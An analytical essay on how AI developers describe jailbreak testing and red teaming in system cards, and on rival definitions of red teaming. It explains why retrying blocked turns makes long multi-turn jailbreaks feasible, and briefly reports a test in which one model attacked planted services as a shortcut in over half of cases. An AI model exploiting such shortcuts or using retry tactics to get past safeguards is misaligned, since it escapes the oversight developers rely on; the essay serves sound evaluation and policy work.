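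OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.6 card why it worries mainly about universal jailbreaks. Serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and if each needed its own jailbreak, the model would perform worse and the attacker's effort would rise "exponentially". Whether it would depends on what happens after a block. Suppose each turn has a 90 percent chance of getting through and an attack needs 50 turns. If one block ends the attempt, the attacker succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time, and the odds fall exponentially as the attack gets longer. If the attacker can retry the blocked turn, 50 turns take about 56 tries, and the effort rises only in proportion to the length. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on account bans and limits on rewinding a conversation.

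AISI and Amazon's researchers had both found narrower jailbreaks, though readers may infer that nobody had found any. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 with a prompt. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, so the dispute was partly about what should count as one.

The two companies' definitions of "universal" differ as well. OpenAI's first check for outside testers is whether an attack produces forbidden output on "multiple examples". A method that worked on six of 20 hacking requests could pass that check and still fall well short of Anthropic's standard of "most or all". The same attack might appear as a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's card and as a narrow one in Anthropic's.

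The figure for hours is less informative than it seems because it is a total. Four thousand hours could be 100 people working 40 hours each, or ten people working 400. If a skilled person needs 200 hours to find a certain jailbreak, nobody in the first group would have time to find it, but the second group would have ample time. The total does not show the longest time any one expert team spent on the version Anthropic released. The longest individual efforts described in the card lasted days, and some of those used a different model with similar safeguards. The card's summary is more careful than the June statement, describing the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" for Anthropic's testers to break.

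#### Every finding mitigated before launch

The firms that attacked GPT-5.6 had access from 3 June 2026 and worked for more than a month. OpenAI writes that "all findings from this testing were mitigated before launch."

Readers can conclude from the sentence that OpenAI acted on each weakness the firms reported. But "mitigated" is weaker than "removed", and a change that cut an attack's success rate from 60 percent to 5 percent would count as mitigation. Readers may also assume that little was left to find, although AISI, which tested the same safeguards, expected more weaknesses.

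OpenAI's sentence would be true whether the firms had stopped finding new jailbreaks by launch or were still finding them at a steady rate. The number of new findings each week would distinguish the two cases. Suppose the firms reported 16 jailbreaks over five weeks. If the weekly counts were 9, 5, 2, 0 and 0, the launch version was probably hard for these testers to break. If they were 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the firms were still finding weaknesses as fast as ever when OpenAI launched.

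OpenAI had worked with these firms over many launches and considers this an advantage, since they know its rules and don't start from scratch. This probably does make them quicker, but OpenAI has also had the most opportunity to train against their methods. If they found fewer problems, the safeguards could have become stronger generally or only against these firms. Results from a new tester in the final week would help to show which.

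#### No evidence of a critical severity jailbreak

For a later model, Anthropic reported: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1."

The qualifying word here is "critical". If it refers to the severity scale that Anthropic had begun drafting with other companies, a universal jailbreak could still rate below critical, for instance because it takes an expert a week to apply. The newer claim could be weaker than the one about Fable 5, since it doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks, or stronger in one respect, since a narrow jailbreak for a very dangerous task might count as critical.

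"Have not found evidence" can also be true no matter how much or how little testing was done. If OpenAI had reported only what the four outside firms found on GPT-6 Astra, the sentence would have been accurate, but readers would not have learned about the jailbreaks that OpenAI's own red teamers found.

For Fable 5.1, the most useful missing fact is how many jailbreaks testers found at each severity level. Ten at the level just below critical would be concerning, while none above the lowest level would be reassuring. Without the count, readers know that the worst finding was below critical but can't tell how far below.

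A developer can state such limits itself. In one Astra test, OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in the hardest tasks of a hacking benchmark. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4 percent of cases and Astra never did. Beside this result, OpenAI states that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges. Six days after publication, it expanded its discussion of such limits. These caveats help readers interpret the result without making it less impressive.

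### Why the cards leave so much out

Security is the most obvious reason to leave details out of a system card. OpenAI describes its published account of GPT-5.6's safeguards as a summary of an internal report that contains information attackers could use. The full report went to the company's Safety Advisory Group, whose recommendation informed the decision to release. OpenAI also keeps its scenarios for novel biological threats out of the card because they might be dangerous. Few people would want it to publish a working jailbreak or the pathogen-making steps its classifiers watch for.

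Publishing test material can also ruin the test, because models can learn the answers from the web. For this reason, OpenAI has never released the 60 questions in a biology evaluation it wrote with Gryphon Scientific, and SecureBio keeps some of its tasks private. Outside firms may also withhold details because their contracts require confidentiality about unreleased models, or because they don't want competitors to learn their methods.

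Time is also short. SecureBio received updated configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November and finished its report a week later, four days before the release. It published a summary on 2 December. A card released with the model can hardly include a full account of testing that ended only days earlier, particularly if the safeguards were still changing.

These are good reasons to leave out prompts, techniques and classifier settings, but weaker reasons to leave out the number of testers, the version, the time each team had or the number of findings. Such facts could help an attacker a little, because a criminal who learns that experts broke the safeguards within hours has reason to try. But OpenAI reported that AISI had broken its safeguards within hours, and also published the cost of its own search. Anthropic has published the hours some outside firms spent and the number of attempts in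 its bounties. If those disclosures were safe, weekly totals of findings would probably be safe too.

Companies are less likely to disclose their other reasons for omitting details. A developer gains by reporting the total hours of testing, which sounds thorough, and leaving out the length of the longest attack, which may be short enough to invite criticism. Readers can't penalise the omission if they don't notice it. State laws that hold a company to its published framework encourage it to be vague about future tests, but they don't stop it from describing past ones.

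Some developers leave more out of their system cards than others. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card for that model a light read and complains that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic includes. That is fair about their length and range, but the difference is smaller on attacks against safeguards, because OpenAI published AISI's unfavourable findings along with its own.

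## Proposals for settling the term

Readers would learn more from a system card that mentions red teaming if everyone meant the same thing by the term. Researchers and companies have suggested four remedies. Some would keep the term broad, and others would reserve it for work that imitates an attacker. A third group would extend it to questioning a project before anyone has built anything. A fourth would give up on the label and have testers disclose what they did.

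### Keeping the term broad

In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* defined AI red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". This AI industry definition came out six days before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the US government's definition.

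The Forum illustrated this with four members' exercises, which have little in common. At Microsoft, more than 20 employees from fields such as law, security and engineering explored the raw GPT-4 model, and more than 50 later tested Bing Chat, with its mitigations in place, in weekly rounds. OpenAI asked outside experts to examine successive versions of GPT-4. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions for another. Anthropic had biosecurity specialists assess whether its model could help someone cause harm. The brief describes adversarial testing as one approach to red teaming, whereas Annex XI of the EU AI Act gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing.

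Microsoft's experience is good evidence for keeping one broad term. Its first round of red teaming began without a fixed list of harms and produced one. The Bing Chat testers started from that list and still found new risks, which led Microsoft to change its priorities. The company then built larger test sets from the examples the testers had collected. When a team explores, attacks and prepares measurements within a few weeks, giving each activity its own name can seem pedantic. Feffer and colleagues also accept that red teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea".

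After analysing public comments to NIST, they concluded that public talk of red teaming does more to calm regulators than to solve the problem, and they object to using it to reassure people. Even companies with experience of red teaming had asked NIST for concrete guidance. The Forum's definition wouldn't help a regulator much, because it would also cover the company that sent its chatbot 500 fixed requests for malware, which was probing a product for harmful outputs in a structured way.

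The Frontier Model Forum has not formally revised its definition. Its *Publications* lists the 2023 brief alongside work up to July 2026, with no successor. But the Forum used narrower wording in two briefs published on 20 December 2024. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* uses the definition in Biden's order and adds that red teaming usually differs from capability evaluation in its "level of adversarialness". A companion brief on biology describes red-team exercises as "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive evaluations" that emphasise whether existing safeguards work. The 500 requests would not fit that description, since a script that ignores the answers is neither dynamic nor interactive. Forum members can still cite whichever wording suits them.

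### Reserving the term for imitated attackers

Security specialists such as Sinha and colleagues want "red teaming" to keep its older meaning, which CSET describes as "emulating the tactics and techniques of an attacker" on a particular computer system or network. People who buy security tests already understand this meaning, so they would know from the label alone that testers had pursued an attacker's goal and tried to get past real defences.

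CSET reports that some red teamers and researchers argue that "red teaming" now covers safety testing too. But safety testing could continue under another name.

A more serious difficulty is that AI researchers don't agree on what the attacker can do. In the papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, some assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, and others one who can tamper with the training data. Others assumed an attacker with enough computing power to search for strings of characters that defeat the safeguards, or with access to versions of the model with and without safety training. All of these studies imitate an adversary, but a model that resists malicious prompts may still be vulnerable to tampering with its training data. Under a strict definition, readers would still need the threat model to interpret a result, though they would at least know to ask for it.

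### Questioning the project first

Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "a critical thinking exercise" for judging whether a planned solution suits its purpose and how well it would hold up. They apply it to seven stages in a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the organisation cannot allow the system to do. During design, the team considers how people might game the system or rely on it too much. At retirement, it considers what happens to stored data and to users who have to move to a replacement. Majumdar and colleagues call this macro-level red teaming, and they call testing the model itself the micro level. A further "meta-level" covers risks that arise when components, organisations and their surroundings interact.

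Their precedent is a unit called *Ipcha Mistabra* ("the opposite side"), which Israeli military intelligence set up after the country's analysts failed to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War. The unit's job was to challenge prevailing assumptions and conclusions, so it didn't need a system to attack.

Questions asked at the design stage can prevent flaws that later testers could only report. Someone could have asked why the furniture shop's support chatbot needed customers' dates of birth. Leaving out that field would have taken almost no effort, and attackers could not then have extracted the dates through the chatbot. The tester in China who paused a weather service's sensors also found a design flaw, but too late for anyone to fix it.

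But organisations already have other names for most of this work. Majumdar and colleagues themselves recommend pre-mortems (imagining how a project could fail before starting it) and comprehensive risk assessments as part of a larger effort that includes red teaming. They also place red teaming within testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which is hard to reconcile with red teaming at a stage when there is nothing to test. If a discussion on paper counted, a company could truthfully say that it had red-teamed a chatbot without sending it a message.

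Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge practical problems as well. Their scheme requires departments to cooperate in ways that are new to many organisations, and it needs software tools that don't yet exist. It also assumes that cybersecurity methods will work on AI systems, whose behaviour is less predictable.

### Disclosing what testers did

If developers described their exercises properly, readers could ignore the label "red teaming". The most detailed basis for such descriptions is the question bank by Feffer and colleagues, which covers an exercise from planning to fixing the problems found.

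Before the exercise, organisers record which version of the model they will test, its guardrails, and its stage in the life cycle. They state whether they want to illustrate a few weaknesses, search for a broad range, or assess one specific danger, and why they gave that danger priority. They also decide what level of risk is acceptable, what would count as success, and whether anyone could reproduce the exercise. Finally, they describe how they selected the team, how many members come from outside, what the members know, what blind spots they may share, and what incentives they have.

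The questions about the exercise itself cover time, computing power, instructions, access to the model, permitted methods and automated tools. One is whether the testers' resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary". Afterwards, organisers report what the exercise cost, how well it met their criteria, who may read the findings, and why they are withholding any details. They also say who will make the repairs, how they will check that the repairs work, and who will be accountable for them.

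Much of this helps readers judge the quality of an exercise but does not show what kind it was. A budget of $50,000, for example, could pay for a break-in, a survey of bias or a benchmark. Five facts are enough to distinguish the rival meanings, and a sixth shows how far readers can rely on the result. The table applies all six to an invented company whose system card says only that its new chatbot "underwent extensive red teaming".

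| Question | What the answer separates | The invented exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did they test, with which safeguards? | Capability elicitation from safeguard testing | A version from four weeks before launch, trained to refuse harmful requests but without the classifier that screens answers |
| Whom did the testers imitate? | Security from safety testing | Ordinary customers |
| What were their instructions? | Open-ended search from tests for named harms | Find "anything harmful", with insults and dangerous medical advice as examples |
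| Could one answer change the next attempt? | Attacks from benchmarks | Yes for 20 contractors; no for a script with 5,000 fixed questions |
| Who received the findings, and for what purpose? | Quality control from independent assessment | The company's engineers, who used them to retrain the model |
| How much effort did they make, and how did they count failures? | Strong from weak evidence | 320 hours of human work, 16 per person; 190 failures, as judged by another AI model |

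"Extensive" now means that 20 people spent two days each on an unfinished chatbot. They found that this version gave answers the judging model considered harmful, and their work probably helped the engineers. It gives almost no information about criminals, because nobody imitated them. It also can't show everything the model can do, because the model was still refusing requests. The engineers have retrained the model and added a classifier for the customers' version, and nobody repeated the tests. The company's original sentence was true, but readers could have taken it to cover anything this exercise left out.

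Feffer and colleagues also suggest a shorter minimum for public reports, which would cover the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, the fixes that followed, and any other evaluations of the same model. A company could report all four without saying whether the safeguards were on, so readers might not be able to tell an elicitation test from a test of safeguards.

Stating plain facts also helps protect against careless summaries. In its 2023 brief, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that DeepMind's methods had generated about 500,000 questions "that elicited offensive responses". The published study reported that its first half million questions drew 18,444 offensive answers, so the Forum seems to have counted the attempts as successes. The brief also says 41 outside experts tested GPT-4, whereas OpenAI's system card says more than 50.

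Developers may reply that disclosure helps attackers. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) weighs greater transparency against the risk of spreading or drawing attention to dangerous information, and proposes three tiers of reporting for tests of biological risk. The concern is reasonable for prompts and findings about pathogens, but the answers in the table contain neither. The question bank also lets organisers withhold details if they explain why.

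The complaint that disclosure sets no standard is harder to answer. A company could truthfully report one afternoon of testing and go ahead with its release. Lawmakers who want companies to test, or who want to reward testing with a legal defence as Colorado did in 2024, still have to say which tests qualify. Feffer and colleagues worry that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", and a disclosure form could become one too if nobody reads it. Disclosure helps most when a buyer or regulator is willing to reject a poor answer.

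### Three hard cases

The proposals give different answers about three kinds of work that people often call red teaming.

| Exercise | Broad definition (Forum, 2023) | Imitated attackers only | Questioning the whole project | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biology expert questions a model without safeguards | Counts | Counts if the expert plays a particular attacker | Counts as micro-level work | State which safeguards were off and whom the expert imitated |
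| An AI attacker runs continuously after release | Counts | Counts if its goals and access match an attacker's | Counts as a part, but is too little alone | Give dates, versions and results, and update them |
| Members of the public look for bias | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts, and they may question the system's purpose | Publish the instructions and say who judged the answers |

#### The biology expert

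Anthropic's 2023 exercise, one of the Frontier Model Forum's four, was close to the first case. According to the Forum, the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts. The experts used a special interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that protect the public version. But Anthropic also taught them to jailbreak the model, so it evidently still refused some requests. The experts were measuring what the model could do and getting around a safeguard in the same conversations.

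The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy would classify a test without any safeguards as a "maximal capability evaluation". The Forum still wants such tests to assume a specific threat, such as a thief who has stolen the weights but has little computing power to retrain them, rather than an adversary with unlimited resources. This brings the tests close to imitating an attacker.

Whether testers imitate an adversary depends on the role they play. A virologist playing an amateur may steer the model away from a mistake that a real amateur would have followed. The transcript could then look much the same as if she had played a trained scientist, so a reader can't tell which role she played unless the organisers record it. Advocates of the strict definition would need that record to apply their rule.

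#### The AI attacker after release

The second exercise can be automated and still count as red teaming, even in the security tradition. Majumdar and colleagues list "continuous automated red teaming", which checks an organisation's defences in real time, among established cybersecurity methods. But they consider red teaming "fundamentally a team exercise", and think software could handle much of the testing now called red teaming. On their view, a company that left an attacking model running and held no wider discussion would be doing only part of red teaming.

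CSET cautions that a red-teaming exercise captures a model at one moment and is no substitute for continuous risk monitoring. An attacker that never stops doesn't provide that monitoring either, because it shows only what its own attempts achieve, not what real users do. It is better to treat the attacker's work as a series of exercises, each against the version running that day.

This case also complicates disclosure, because a system card published at launch can't include attacks that haven't happened. The company would have to publish dated updates. It might report that its attacker made 40,000 attempts against three versions between March and May and succeeded nine times, and that engineers took four days on average to fix each weakness. A single success rate for the whole period wouldn't show whether the latest version was better or worse than the one before it.

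#### The public and bias

The strict definition most clearly excludes exercises in which members of the public look for bias. Participants don't imitate an attacker, since no attacker is involved when someone receives worse advice because of a foreign name, so the exercise needs another name. Renaming it would cause fewer problems than it might seem. Colorado's 2024 text, for instance, also protected companies that discovered discrimination through user feedback, so a company could have used the defence without calling the exercise red teaming.

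Majumdar and colleagues want the public to have a larger part in red teaming, and they want testers to consider what different communities count as harm. If people could raise concerns from a system's inception, job applicants could ask whether an employer should use AI to sort applications at all. They can't raise this by prompting a finished system, even if they find many biased answers, and an employer that has already bought the system has little reason to welcome the question.

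Disclosure has to include who the judges were and what instructions the testers received, since instructions influence what testers find. In the *STAR* study, annotators from the targeted group found hate speech more often than other annotators. An organiser could therefore lower the reported bias by choosing different judges, without changing the model or the public's prompts.

The hard cases favour disclosure as a general remedy. All three exercises count as red teaming under the broad definition and as parts of a larger project under the whole-project approach, so neither distinguishes them. The strict definition does distinguish them, but applying it depends on facts that disclosure would require anyway. It would still be useful in a contract, so that a buyer who wants an attack on its product doesn't receive a survey of bias.

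### Definitions since 2025

No standards body, government or group of developers appears to have settled on a common definition in 2025 or 2026. NIST came closest in January 2025, when it copied the definition in Biden's order into the glossary of a draft. Trump revoked the order days later. The EU's code of practice and the state laws on advanced models did not define the term.

US agencies still use the term in different ways. *AI Red Teaming*, from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and treats it as a subset of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Under this definition, an outside firm that ran a benchmark would be red teaming, but Microsoft's in-house AI red team would not. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses the term for something more adversarial. Its *Insights into AI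 Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes contests in which participants "compete to develop new attacks against AI models and defenses".

Some organisations now write about AI testing with little or no mention of red teaming. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommends threat-simulation, capability and third-party assessments, and never uses the term. It also recommends that NIST give separate guidance for models and systems, and compare the risk from an AI model with the risk from existing tools. In August 2026, NIST released a draft framework for evaluating AI. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the framework helps organisations build evaluations around their own objectives, "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests".

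The most likely source of a shared definition is the international standard on red teaming, part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119, which ISO/IEC registered as a project in April 2025 and which is to include "definitions and terminology specific to red teaming". A companion, part 8, depends on that definition, which the committee has yet to finish. According to ISO/IEC, part 8 treats red teaming as one of several methods for assessing the quality of text-generating systems. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reported that Singapore put part 8 forward at a committee meeting in April 2026, which more than 35 national bodies attended.
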